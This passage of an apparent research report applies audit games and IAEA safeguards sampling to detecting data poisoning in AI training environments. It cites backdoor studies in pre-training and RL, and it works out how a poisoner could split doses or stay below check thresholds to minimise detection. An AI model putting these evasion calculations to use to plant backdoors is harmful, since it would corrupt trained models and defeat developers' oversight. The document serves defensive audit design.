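| 60% | 0.03% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The 26% audit rate that was enough to deter a perfectly informed poisoner now fails more than a third of the time, because the contractor may happen to see a run with few audits. The best rate is around 60%, which costs more than twice as much as the ideal commitment but less than half as much as the equilibrium. A developer would need a smaller margin if it published audit records that suppliers could trust, so a fully informed poisoner can be cheaper to deter than a partly informed one.

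One argument for keeping the audit rate secret is that some poisoners may assume it is higher than it is. A developer that can audit only 10% of its environments gains nothing by announcing a rate too low to deter anyone. Secrecy stops protecting the developer once a poisoner counts the audits or learns the rate from an insider.

### How people respond to announced odds

Tax authorities have tested whether telling people their chance of an audit changes what they do. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a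 50% chance of an audit.

Both the letters and past audits led people to report more of the income that only they could report. Letters saying an audit was certain had a larger effect than the other letters. Neither the letters nor past audits changed the income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, where there was already almost no evasion.

This supports the main assumption behind commitment, that people respond to the stated odds as well as to the warning itself. It doesn't show that a rate such as 26% would deter anyone, because both stated probabilities were far higher. A personal letter from the tax office is also harder to ignore than a general rule in a supplier's contract.

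Taxpayers may be poor stand-ins for determined poisoners. The tax authority knows who they are and can fine them, so they always have something to lose. Most of them didn't become taxpayers in order to cheat, whereas a saboteur may have taken a job at a supplier in order to poison environments. A letter that makes most evaders honest is valuable to a treasury even if a stubborn minority ignores it, but a developer could lose most of the benefit of deterrence to a single poisoner who isn't afraid of an audit. The average response among taxpayers gives no information about that person.

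### Warning a suspect before the audit

An announcement gives every poisoner the same information, whereas in a *signalling audit game* the auditor can warn some people that an audit of their own case may follow. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed the idea in *To Warn or Not to Warn* for hospitals, where staff sometimes open the records of neighbours, relatives or celebrities without a medical reason.

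When a hospital employee's request looks suspicious, the system either shows a warning or stays silent. A warned employee can withdraw the request or proceed. At the end of the day, the hospital audits some of the suspicious requests. It commits in advance to the probability of each combination of warning and audit, and an attacker is assumed to know these probabilities. The hospital chooses them so that a warned attacker expects to lose by proceeding.

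In a version of the basic game, the developer has the staff to audit only 10% of the environments, well below the 25% it needs for deterrence. Without warnings, the poisoner always attacks and the developer loses 112.1. If the developer instead warns the supplier about 40% of the environments and confines its audits to those, each warned environment has a 25% chance of an audit, just enough to make the poisoner withdraw it. The other 60% get no warning and no audit, and the attack succeeds there. The developer's loss falls to 72.1 with no extra audits. The poisoner's expected payoff is 0.6 in both cases, so it has no reason to avoid a developer that warns.

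Yan and colleagues proved that, in their model, warnings never leave the auditor worse off and don't change the overall probability of an audit for each type of request. But warnings also deter honest people. In three months of the hospital's logs, staff abandoned 18.6% of the requests that triggered a warning, and the great majority of alerts were false. If warnings deter too many honest people, the best policy is to send none.

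The method was tested on access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, with about 10.75 million accesses over 56 working days and roughly 460 alerts a day. Warnings improved the auditor's expected payoff by 16% with 30 audits a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. These figures assume the lowest penalty for scaring off an honest user, and 1% of the audit budget reserved for people who withdraw and try again. With the highest penalty and 5% reserved, the gains were 3%, 31% and 62% for the same numbers of audits.

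These gains were calculated from a model in which a domain expert supplied the payoffs and the attacker was perfectly rational. In *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022) criticize such models for assuming that the auditor has perfect information about attackers. They propose a strategy for repeated encounters that limits an attacker's gain no matter what the attacker does, but they tested it only in simulations.

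The larger problem is that a poisoner can spread poison over a batch of training environments, whereas the hospital model has one attacker who makes one request. Suppose 20 environments in a batch of 1,000 carry poison and the developer audits 10% of the batch. Without warnings, the developer has about an 81% chance of finding at least one. With the warning scheme above, the poisoner cleans the eight or so environments that receive a warning and leaves the other twelve poisoned. The developer never audits an environment it hasn't warned about, so its chance of finding the poison falls to zero.

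## Poisoning a few environments heavily or many lightly

In the examples so far, the auditor had a fixed chance of recognising poison, usually 80%, however much of it an environment contained. But a small fault is presumably harder to spot than a large one, and the poisoner chooses the size. A poisoner who needs a certain amount of poison in training can put it in a few environments, which auditors rarely draw but usually recognise as poisoned, or spread it over many, which auditors draw often but may not recognise. Someone stealing from a store of nuclear material has the same choice, and nuclear inspectors have a standard way to calculate its effect. Applying their method to training environments is an inference, and no study appears to have measured how an auditor's chance of recognising poison changes with the amount.

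### Identification probability per unit of dose

Let the *dose* s be the amount of poison in one environment, for instance the number of poisoned tasks. The poisoner needs a total dose D and divides it equally among r environments, so each gets s = D/r. The identification probability now depends on the dose, so d becomes d(s). With audit rate f, the shortcut formula for the detection probability becomes

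P ≈ 1 − (1 − f × d(s))^(D/s).

When f is small, 1 − f × d(s) is very close to exp(−f × d(s)), and therefore

P ≈ 1 − exp(−f × D × d(s)/s).

The developer sets f and the attack requires D, so the poisoner controls only s. Detection is least likely at the dose that minimises d(s)/s, the identification probability per unit of dose. Apart from rounding, a poisoner with enough environments to choose from can't do better with unequal doses. These replace the exponent with a sum over environments, and each unit of dose adds at least the minimum of d(s)/s to that sum.

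The best dose depends on the shape of d(s). If d is constant, d/s falls as the dose grows, so the poisoner should use as few environments as possible. The same is true if d starts from zero and is concave, meaning each extra unit of poison adds less to the auditor's chance of detection than the one before.

When an auditor reads only some of an environment's tasks, the chance of detection is a concave function of the number of poisoned tasks, so each additional one raises it by less than the last. Suppose each environment has 1,000 tasks, and the auditor reads 20 at random and recognises any that are poisoned. The auditor will detect an environment with 200 poisoned tasks with probability 1 − 0.8^20, or 99%, and one with 10 poisoned tasks with probability 18%. If each environment has a 5% chance of being audited, a poisoner who puts all 200 poisoned tasks in one environment has a 4.9% chance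 of being caught. Putting 10 in each of 20 environments raises that chance to 17%.

If d is convex, small doses are almost undetectable and each further unit adds more to the risk of detection than the last, so the poisoner should spread the poison as thinly as possible. If d is proportional to the dose, the split hardly matters.

An S-shaped d is convex at low doses and concave at high ones. The ratio d(s)/s rises to a peak and then falls, so it is lowest at either the heaviest dose an environment can hold or the lightest dose the poisoner can manage. This shape seems plausible for environments because an auditor may blame one or two wrong verdicts on a careless contractor, become suspicious after several, and be no more certain after a hundred than after fifty.

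### A worked example

Take D = 100, with room for at most 20 units in one environment, an audit rate of 5%, and

d(s) = s² / (s² + 25).

An auditor recognises a dose of 5 half the time. The function is invented, but it has the S shape.

| Poisoned environments (r) | Dose in each (s) | Identification probability d(s) | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
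| 5 | 20 | 94% | 23% | 21% |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 2 | 14% | 92% | 29% |
| 100 | 1 | 3.8% | 99% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.04% | 100% | 2% |

The poisoner does worst with 20 environments, because d(s)/s peaks at a dose of 5. Poisoning five environments heavily or a hundred lightly is safer for the poisoner. Spreading the poison over 80 environments carries about the same risk as concentrating it in five. A contractor who can touch only 50 is therefore better off concentrating the poison, while a supplier that controls the whole batch is better off spreading it. At an audit rate of 50%, the break-even point falls to just under 60 environments, so heavy auditing makes spreading somewhat more attractive.

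The 2% in the last row depends on an auditor recognising one poisoned environment in 2,500 at that dose, a rate that would be hard to measure. If auditors instead had at least a 1% chance of recognising poison in any amount, perhaps because they compare some files with a trusted copy, the poisoner's best choice would be to poison about 200 environments, with an 18% chance of detection. Poisoning all 1,000 would raise that chance to about 40%. A small but reliable chance of noticing tiny doses therefore protects the developer much better than the same improvement at high doses would. The auditor must be recognising real poison, though, because flagging 1% of all environments, clean ones included, provides no such protection.

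If the developer only discards the environments it catches, the expected amount of poison removed is f × D × d(s), so the poisoner minimises d(s) itself and always spreads the poison. In the example, the audit removes an average of 4.7 of the 100 units when the poison is in five environments, and only 0.2 when it is in a hundred.

### The worst case in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to plan inspections without knowing how a thief, whom it calls the diverter, would divide the theft among items. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe the calculation for one stratum, a group of similar items such as uranium cylinders. The stratum has N items, each with declared content x. The diverter wants an amount M, usually one *significant quantity*, which for plutonium is 8 kg. It takes M/r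 from each of r items and leaves the records unchanged. Since no item contains more than x, r has to be at least M/x.

An inspector measures an item with a method whose relative standard deviation is δ, and raises an alarm if the result is more than three standard deviations below the declared content. If measurement errors follow the normal distribution, the identification probability is

1 − Φ[(3δ − M/(xr)) / ((1 − M/(xr)) × δ)],

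where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is an S-shaped function of the share missing from each item. It doesn't fall to zero as r grows, but to 0.13%, which is the method's false-alarm rate.

The inspectors combine this probability with the hypergeometric chance of selecting falsified items, calculate the detection probability for many values of r, and report the lowest. Bevill and colleagues note that the detection probability is "neither monotonic nor convex" in r, so the inspectors have to search across values of r to find the minimum.

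Their example is a uranium enrichment plant with a stratum of 600 cylinders, each containing 8,000 kg of natural uranium. The diverter needs 10,000 kg. Inspectors measure 40 cylinders with a crude method (δ = 15%), 20 with a better one (5%) and 4 with a very precise one (0.2%). With these figures, the formulas give roughly the following.

| Cylinders the diverter takes from | Share missing from each | Detection probability |
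|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 31% | 17% |
| 6 | 21% | 21% |
| 14 | 9% | 13% |
| 150 | 0.8% | 64% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 17% |

The detection probability dips each time the missing share becomes too small for one of the methods, then rises because there are more falsified cylinders to find. The minimum is 13.2%, at about 14 cylinders, but an inspector who calculated only the two extremes would report 17%. About half of the 17% at 600 cylinders comes from false alarms that would occur even if nothing were missing. The rule that an S-shaped d favours one of the extremes fails when auditors use several methods, because each method adds its own S-shaped curve.

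A developer could run the same calculation for a batch of environments and report the worst case over all r, without having to guess which strategy the poisoner prefers. The calculation requires values of d(s). Nuclear inspectors get theirs from instruments with known errors, but a developer would have to get them by running the planted-fault test described earlier at several doses.

### Mixing quick and deep checks

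The three methods correspond to three sizes of theft. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a *gross defect* as an item from which all or most of the material is missing. In a *partial defect*, some fraction of the material remains, and in a *bias defect*, only a small fraction is missing. Crude instruments can detect gross defects, but bias defects require precise and usually slower measurements.

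Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling*, calculated how well a mix of inspection methods works in a hypothetical pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies. Each assembly contains 96 fuel pins, and the diverter needs 384, or four assemblies' worth. Their inspection plan has 10 quick checks that detect only an empty assembly, 65 medium checks that detect the loss of about 30% of the pins, and 25 deep checks that detect a single missing pin.

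The diverter's best choice is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which carries a 13% chance of detection. At 29 pins per assembly, the medium checks could detect the theft, and the chance would rise to 40%. Emptying four assemblies carries a 15% chance of detection, and taking one pin from each of 384 assemblies carries a 98% chance. An informed diverter therefore stays just below the threshold of a less thorough check, so the quick and medium checks detect nothing. These checks still help because they force the diverter to spread the theft over more assemblies, which gives the deep checks more chances to detect it.

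Joyce and colleagues also tested an unequal theft from a pond of 2,000 assemblies, with 30 pins missing from each of 10 assemblies and 4 from each of another 21. The inspection plan, designed for a 50% chance of detecting equal thefts, detected this one 91% of the time. They also proved that the order in which inspectors draw samples for the different methods doesn't affect the detection probability, which corrected an earlier calculation.

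A quick check might be a script that feeds wrong answers to an environment's verifier and counts how many it accepts. A deep check might be an expert spending a day trying to exploit the environment. Suppose a deep check detects any dose, while a quick check detects only doses of 10 or more but takes a tenth of the effort. The developer has the resources for 50 deep checks on a batch of 1,000 environments, and can replace any of them with ten quick checks on other environments. The poisoner again needs a total dose of 100, with at most 20 per environment. It can put 20 units in each of five environments, or about 9 units in each of 11 and stay below the quick check's threshold.

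| Deep checks | Quick checks | Detection if 5 environments carry 20 each | Detection if 11 environments carry about 9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 23% | 43% |
| 45 | 50 | 39% | 40% |
| 40 | 100 | 53% | 36% |
| 0 | 500 | 97% | 0% |

If the developer uses only deep checks, the poisoner fills five environments and faces a 23% chance of detection. Exchanging five deep checks for quick ones raises the worst-case chance of detection to 39%. Exchanging more lowers it again, and a developer that used only quick checks would never find a poisoner who knew the threshold. If the quick check is an automatic script that takes almost no resources to run, the developer can run it on every environment. The poisoner then can't use heavy doses, and the 50 deep checks give a 43% chance of detection.

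A better quick check also reduces the number of deep checks needed. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981), a report for the IAEA, shows this with a stratum of 4,000 items that contain 20 kg of uranium each, where inspectors must have a 95% chance of detecting a theft of 2,500 kg. If the quick check misses losses of up to 40% of an item, the diverter can take 8 kg from each of about 313 items, and inspectors need 39 precise measurements. If it misses only losses of up to 5%, the diverter has to take 1 kg from each of 2,500 items, and five precise measurements are enough.

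None of these checks helps much if the poisoner can also stay below the deep check's threshold. Auditors might address this by testing the audited environments together as well as separately. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* analyses inspection plans that add such a pooled test, which uses the differences between declared and measured values across all the items in a sample.

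Pooling measurements across environments can help the developer detect light poisoning. Suppose poison shifts some measurement of each environment by half a standard deviation, and the developer measures 50 environments. Testing them one at a time, with an alarm at three standard deviations, gives a 27% chance of at least one alarm, compared with 6 or 7% if there were no poison. The average of all 50 shifts by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations, because averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √50. The same alarm threshold applied to the average detects the poison 70% of the time, with far fewer false alarms. That figure assumes every environment is poisoned. If only a tenth are, the pooled test almost never raises an alarm. The developer also needs something to measure, such as the share of wrong answers each verifier accepts, and an honest baseline to compare it with.

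### How much poison is enough

The total dose D has been a fixed number so far. The best evidence on its real size comes from pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

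One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor any model, while 250 did at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Fine-tuning existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger showed the same pattern, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

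This doesn't establish that 250 is the right number for training environments. The experiment used gibberish partly because producing it is a simple behaviour and easy to measure. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. The pre-training experiments also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

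Guo and colleagues more recently used 200 poisoned tasks to implant a backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiers. They mixed these tasks into sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems or 13,000 science questions. After training, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 77% of harmful requests that included the trigger, compared with 9% to 25% before. The attack worked about equally well when they varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned tasks constant. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by example, needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect, so the number of poisoned items required depends on the kind of training as well as on the goal.

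This attack needs a long passage of instructions as its trigger, which makes the poisoned tasks easier to spot. Guo and colleagues tested only backdoors that remove a model's refusals. They used models that were small by current standards and a much narrower range of clean data than the pre-training study.

Later reinforcement learning on clean tasks may not remove a backdoor either. In *Malice in Agentland*, a model fine-tuned on data with 5% poison responded to its trigger 99.7% of the time. After a round of GRPO that rewarded only successful outcomes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, but the backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time. The reward didn't penalize the backdoor because the backdoor didn't interfere with the task.

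If poisoning requires a few hundred tasks, the developer's chance of catching it depends on how those tasks are divided among environments. Suppose each of 200 poisoned tasks is a separate environment and the developer audits 5% of the batch. An auditor who recognised only 7% of the poisoned tasks they inspected would still find at least one more often than not, and an auditor who recognised 80% would almost certainly do so. But a single environment can be a generator that produces thousands of tasks, so one environment could supply all 200 poisoned tasks.

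The total dose may also depend on how the poison is spread over time. In the English-to-German experiment, Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples made up a large part of a training batch, the model needed to see more of them for the attack to work. They suggest that the model has to encounter poison in a certain number of separate training steps. A poisoner who puts all the poison in one environment might therefore need a larger dose if the developer trains on that environment in a single block. The developer might shuffle its tasks among thousands of others for ordinary reasons, which would remove this obstacle.

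### Limiting each environment's share of training

If one environment can carry the whole dose, r = 1 and the detection probability is exactly f × d. Even a perfect auditor can't raise this probability above the audit rate, so a developer that audits 5% of its environments has at most a 5% chance of detecting the poisoning. Anthropic makes a related point that an attacker who was sure of getting one poisoned web page into the training data could make the page bigger.

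In safeguards, the size of the items limits this strategy. One of the plutonium strata in Bevill and colleagues' examples has seven items of 8.9 kg, so a single item contains more than the 8 kg the diverter needs. Another has 23 items of 0.4 kg, so the diverter has to falsify at least 20 of them, and three random measurements will almost certainly include a falsified item.

The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the sample size when measurement error is negligible:

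n = N × (1 − β^(1/r)),

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft and r is the minimum number of falsified items, M/x rounded up. For a batch of 1,000 and a 50% chance of detection, the formula requires 500 inspections if one item is enough for the diverter, 130 if five are necessary and 35 if 20 are.

Environments have no natural size limit of this kind, but a developer can impose one by capping how much of the training any single environment supplies. The next table uses the S-shaped example again, with an audit rate of 5% and a poisoner who has access to 50 environments.

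| Largest dose one environment can carry | Fewest environments needed | Detection if the poisoner uses the fewest | Detection at the poisoner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 21% | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 34% | 29% |
| 5 | 20 | 40% | 29% |

Tightening the cap from 100 to 20 quadruples the detection probability without extra audits. Below a cap of about 12, the poisoner does better to spread the dose over all 50 environments, and further tightening doesn't help. If the poisoner could reach 1,000 environments, spreading the dose as thinly as possible would reduce the detection probability to 2% under any of these caps. A cap prevents heavy poisoning, but the developer still needs a check that is sensitive to small doses.

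Caps are most useful when environments differ greatly in size. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, point out that the agency's plans treat every item in a stratum as having the average weight. An older analysis, *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, calls that assumption generally invalid to some extent and works out how to adjust the sample. The same error could be serious for a developer. If its environments can carry a dose of 20 on average but a few can carry 100, a developer using the average would calculate a detection probability of 21%, while the probability of catching a poisoner who picks one of the large environments is only 5%.

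Making all environments smaller doesn't help by itself. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments with 100 tasks each and audits 50 of them. A poisoner who needs 200 tasks fills two environments, and the sample includes 0.1 poisoned environments on average. If the developer splits every environment in half, the poisoner has to fill four, but 50 audits now cover only 2.5% of the 2,000 environments, so the average is still 0.1. Splitting helps only if the smaller environments take less time to audit, so that the same staff can check more of them.

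A percentage cap also weakens as the training set grows, if the number of poisoned tasks needed stays constant. In a training set of 8,000 tasks, a cap of 0.1% allows eight tasks per environment, so a poisoner who needs 200 has to use at least 25 environments. In a set of a million tasks, the same cap allows 1,000 tasks per environment, so one environment is enough. To keep the limit at eight tasks, the developer would need 125,000 environments.

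Auditing a larger set of environments would be expensive because the developer would need more audits to have the same chance of finding a poisoned one. If 25 of 1,000 environments are poisoned and an audit of a poisoned environment has an 80% chance of identifying it, 50 random audits have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If 25 of 125,000 are poisoned, 50 audits have less than a 1% chance, and the developer would need 6,250 to get back to 64%.

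A strict cap would also harm the training itself. An environment that can generate endless varied tasks may be among the most useful a developer owns, and the cap would leave most of its output unused. The developer would have to fill the gap with environments that are less useful or more expensive, perhaps from suppliers it knows less well. No one seems to have measured how much such a cap reduces a model's performance. A developer could avoid some of the loss by exempting its largest environments from the cap and auditing every one of them, since a poisoner gains nothing from an environment's size if it is certain to be audited and the auditor is good at recognising large doses.

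## Dividing the audits among suppliers and types of environment

Auditing all of the largest environments and only a few of the others is a simple case of *stratified sampling*. The developer sorts its environments into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. A stratum might hold one supplier's environments, all the coding tasks, or everything above a certain size. The developer must then decide how many audits each stratum gets. Nuclear inspectors have a formula for this, and the mathematics behind it applies to any collection of items from which a cheater needs a fixed total amount. Applying the formula to training environments is an inference, and the suppliers in the examples below are invented.

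### Why proportional audits fail

Statisticians often stratify to estimate an average, such as the concentration of a pollutant across a site. The simplest plan is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size, so that the sample has the same mix of strata as the whole. *Material-based Stratification* describes a refinement, which is to take more samples from the strata where values vary most, because their averages are harder to estimate.

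Both plans assume that the pollutant stays where it is. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, argue that standard statistics is not enough for nuclear inspections because a state may plan a violation strategically. It is also not enough against a poisoner who can choose which stratum to poison.

Suppose supplier A has delivered 800 environments that can each carry a dose of 1, and supplier B has delivered 200 that can each carry a dose of 5. The poisoner needs a total dose of 20, so it must fill 20 of A's environments, four of B's, or some mixture. The developer can carry out 50 audits. We assume for now that an auditor always recognises a poisoned environment (d = 1). The table uses the shortcut formula for the detection probability.

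| Where the poison is | 40 audits for A, 10 for B | 25 for A, 25 for B | 23 for A, 27 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of A's environments | 64% | 47% | 44% |
| 10 of A's and 2 of B's | 46% | 44% | 44% |
| 4 of B's environments | 19% | 41% | 44% |

Proportional allocation gives 40 audits to A and 10 to B, so every environment has a 5% chance of an audit. A poisoner who knows this uses four of B's environments and faces a 19% chance of detection. With 23 audits for A and 27 for B, the chance of detection is about 44% whichever supplier's environments are poisoned.

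### Deriving the minimax allocation

Let stratum h contain N_h environments that can each carry a dose x_h, and let the poisoner need a total dose M. The developer audits n_h of them and is willing to accept a non-detection probability of b. A poisoner who uses only stratum h has to fill M/x_h environments. Each escapes the audit with probability 1 − n_h/N_h, so they all escape with probability (1 − n_h/N_h)^(M/x_h). Setting this equal to b and solving for n_h gives the IAEA's sample-size formula from the previous section, without rounding M/x_h up to a whole number:

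n_h = N_h × (1 − b^(x_h/M)).

This calculation assumes that the poisoner stays within one stratum, but the result also holds for any mixture of strata, because each unit of dose carries the same risk of detection in all of them. Suppose the poisoner fills q_h environments in each stratum h, so that the sum of q_h × x_h over all strata is M. The poison in stratum h goes undetected with probability b^(q_h × x_h/M). Multiplying these probabilities gives an exponent of M/M = 1, so the overall non-detection probability is again b.

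Any other division of the same number of audits would give fewer to at least one stratum. If that stratum can hold the whole dose, the poisoner could put it all there and escape with a probability higher than b. The formula therefore gives the minimax allocation, which makes the poisoner's best chance of escape as low as possible. For 50 audits in the example, b is about 0.56, and the formula gives the 23 and 27 audits in the table.

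The poisoner can also limit the developer's chance of finding poison. If it poisons about one in 90 of each supplier's environments (roughly nine of A's and two of B's), an audit is about equally likely to find poison at either supplier. Fifty audits then have about a 43% chance of finding some, however the developer divides them. This matches the earlier figure, apart from a small approximation error.

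However, the minimax allocation depends on what the developer does after finding a poisoned environment. If the developer only discards the poisoned environments it catches, the expected share of the dose removed from a stratum equals the audit rate there. The poisoner would use the stratum with the lowest rate, so the developer's best choice is proportional allocation, which makes all the rates equal. In the example, that removes 5% of the poison on average. The split of 23 and 27 audits would remove only 2.9%, because the poisoner would move to supplier A. A developer that switches to the minimax formula therefore also needs to follow up every find with a full check, or it will remove less poison than it would with proportional allocation.

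### What the developer needs to know

Nobody has an estimate of M for training environments, but a developer with a fixed number of audits doesn't need one to divide them, provided no single environment can carry more than the poisoner needs. Writing u for b^(1/M) turns the formula into n_h = N_h × (1 − u^(x_h)), and the developer can find the u for which the audits add up to its budget without knowing M. With 50 audits, u is about 0.971, and the division is 23 and 27 whether the poisoner needs a dose of 5, 20 or 100. The detection probability, 1 − u^M, does depend on M, and is about 14% for a dose of 5, 44% for 20 and 95% for 100.

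The developer doesn't need absolute capacities either, because multiplying every x_h by the same number leaves the division unchanged. It could estimate relative capacity from the number of training tasks each environment supplies. This assumes that an environment's power to corrupt a model grows in proportion to its number of tasks, which no one appears to have tested, but it is a more reasonable guess than treating all environments as equal.

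When audit rates are low, a rule of thumb is to divide the audits in proportion to N_h × x_h, the total dose that each stratum could carry. Supplier A could carry 800 and supplier B 1,000, so A gets 22 audits and B gets 28. The worst-case detection probability is then 43%, about one percentage point below the best possible.

Shifting audits toward the environments that are quickest to audit can lower the chance of catching a poisoner. Suppose an audit takes one day for A's environments and four days for B's, and the developer has about 50 days. The formula gives roughly eight audits to A and ten to B, almost the same ratio as before, with a worst-case detection probability of about 18%. Cutting B's audits in half would free enough time for 20 more audits of A's environments, but the poisoner would respond by using B's environments, and the detection probability would fall to about 10%.

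Imperfect auditors make a bigger difference. If auditors recognise a poisoned environment in stratum h with probability d_h, it escapes with probability 1 − d_h × n_h/N_h, and the formula becomes

n_h = (N_h/d_h) × (1 − b^(x_h/M)).

If d is 0.8 for both suppliers, the division stays the same and the detection probability falls from 44% to 37%. If d is 0.8 for A but only 0.4 for B, perhaps because B's code is harder to read, A should get 15 audits and B 35, which gives a detection probability of about 25%. The old division would give 20%. The developer should therefore send more audits to the environments where each audit is less effective, until it audits all of them. This version still assumes that the poisoner fills each environment it uses. A poisoner who can choose the dose will use the one with the least risk per unit, as the previous section explained, and d_h then has to reflect that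 choice.

### The formula in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) sets out the formula with d = 1 and illustrates it with a plant that makes fuel from low-enriched uranium. The plant has seven strata, and a diverter wants 1,500 kg of uranium. The inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing the theft. The formula requires 470 inspections for the 12,000 items that contain 20 kg each, 475 for the 47,760 items that contain 5 kg each, and only 49 for the other five strata combined.

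For the three ways of dividing the theft among the strata in the manual, the inspectors' chance of missing it ranges from 4.3% to 4.9%. These figures are slightly below 5% because the inspectors round every sample size up. If they instead divided the same 994 inspections in proportion to the number of items in each stratum, a diverter who took everything from the 20 kg items would have about a 33% chance of escaping detection.

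The agency's rule was that each stratum's sample should be large enough to detect the theft if all of it came from that stratum. The manual compares these sample sizes with a minimax solution, in which the diverter picks the items that are hardest to catch and the inspector picks the best sample in reply. The minimax solution gives 479 and 477 inspections for the two largest strata, instead of 470 and 475, and the same numbers for the other five. Planning each stratum separately therefore comes very close to the best plan for the whole plant.

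This result assumes that the diverter empties each item it falsifies, that the inspector recognises an empty item, and that all items in a stratum contain the same amount. The formula also uses the shortcut for the detection probability, so it gives larger samples than necessary, especially when the falsified items make up much of the stratum.

For example, take a stratum of 30 environments in which the poisoner has to poison 20. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives five audits, but three are enough. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr, 2016) shows that the exact sample size is never more than three below the agency's figure in any case relevant to safeguards. Three extra inspections matter little in a sample of 470. They would matter more to a developer with 50 audits and ten suppliers, which should use the exact calculation.

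In *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, Sanborn (1981) showed that better approximations can also reduce the number of precise measurements. The smaller samples keep the formula's most useful property, that the detection probability depends on the total amount of falsification, not on how the diverter distributes it.

The best division changes if the inspector judges all the measurements together. In *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983) used data from a plant in Hanau, West Germany, that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. They assumed that the inspector adds up the differences between declared and measured amounts over the whole plant and raises an alarm if the total is too large. The number of measurements in each stratum should then be proportional to N_h × σ_h/√c_h, where σ_h is the random error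 of a measurement and c_h is its cost. In their model, this division is best against an operator who falsifies every item slightly and, under certain conditions, against one who falsifies only some items.

This is also the rule for estimating a total in an ordinary survey, and it works against an adversary here because the test itself estimates a total. A developer that relied on a pooled measurement, such as the share of wrong answers that verifiers accept, would take more measurements where they are noisy and fewer where they are expensive. If each audit only shows whether an environment is poisoned, the developer should use the capacity formula instead.

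### Why separate plans can overstate protection

Real measurements sometimes miss a theft, and the risk is then no longer a simple sum across strata. The IAEA has traditionally calculated the worst case for each stratum separately, assuming that the diverter takes everything from that one. Bevill and colleagues also calculated the *aggregate detection probability*, which is the chance of catching the theft in at least one stratum. It equals one minus the product of the strata's non-detection probabilities. They then looked for the division of the theft among strata that makes this probability lowest.

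Their uranium enrichment plant has three strata: the 600 cylinders of natural uranium described in the previous section, 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, and 500 of enriched uranium. The diverter needs either 20,000 kg of depleted uranium, 10,000 kg of natural uranium, enriched uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235, or a combination, such as half of one amount and half of another.

| Where the diverter takes the material | Lowest detection probability |
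|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 13.2% |
| Depleted or enriched uranium only | 15.5% |
| About 80% from enriched, 20% from depleted | 11.2% |

Each enriched cylinder contains 60 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter who takes all 75 kg from this stratum has to falsify at least two. A diverter who takes only 59.8 kg can get it from a single cylinder, and inspectors, who measure 44 of the 500, have an 8.8% chance of selecting it. The rest of the theft is 4,040 kg of depleted uranium. According to the paper's formulas, the safest way to take it is to remove about 17 kg from each of some 240 cylinders, which adds a risk of only 2.6%. This combination is the worst case, and it includes no natural uranium, although that stratum looks the weakest when inspectors consider each stratum separately.

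A developer could make the same mistake when planning audits of environments. Suppose each environment in a stratum can carry a dose of 15 and the poisoner needs 20. The developer might reason that the poisoner must use two of them, and therefore audit 29% of the stratum for a 50% chance of finding at least one. But the poisoner can fill one environment and put the remaining 5 units in another stratum. If the developer has used the formula to plan that other stratum, the overall detection probability is about 40%. The formula avoids the error because it uses the fraction 20/15 without rounding up to two, so a developer following it would audit 41% of the first stratum.

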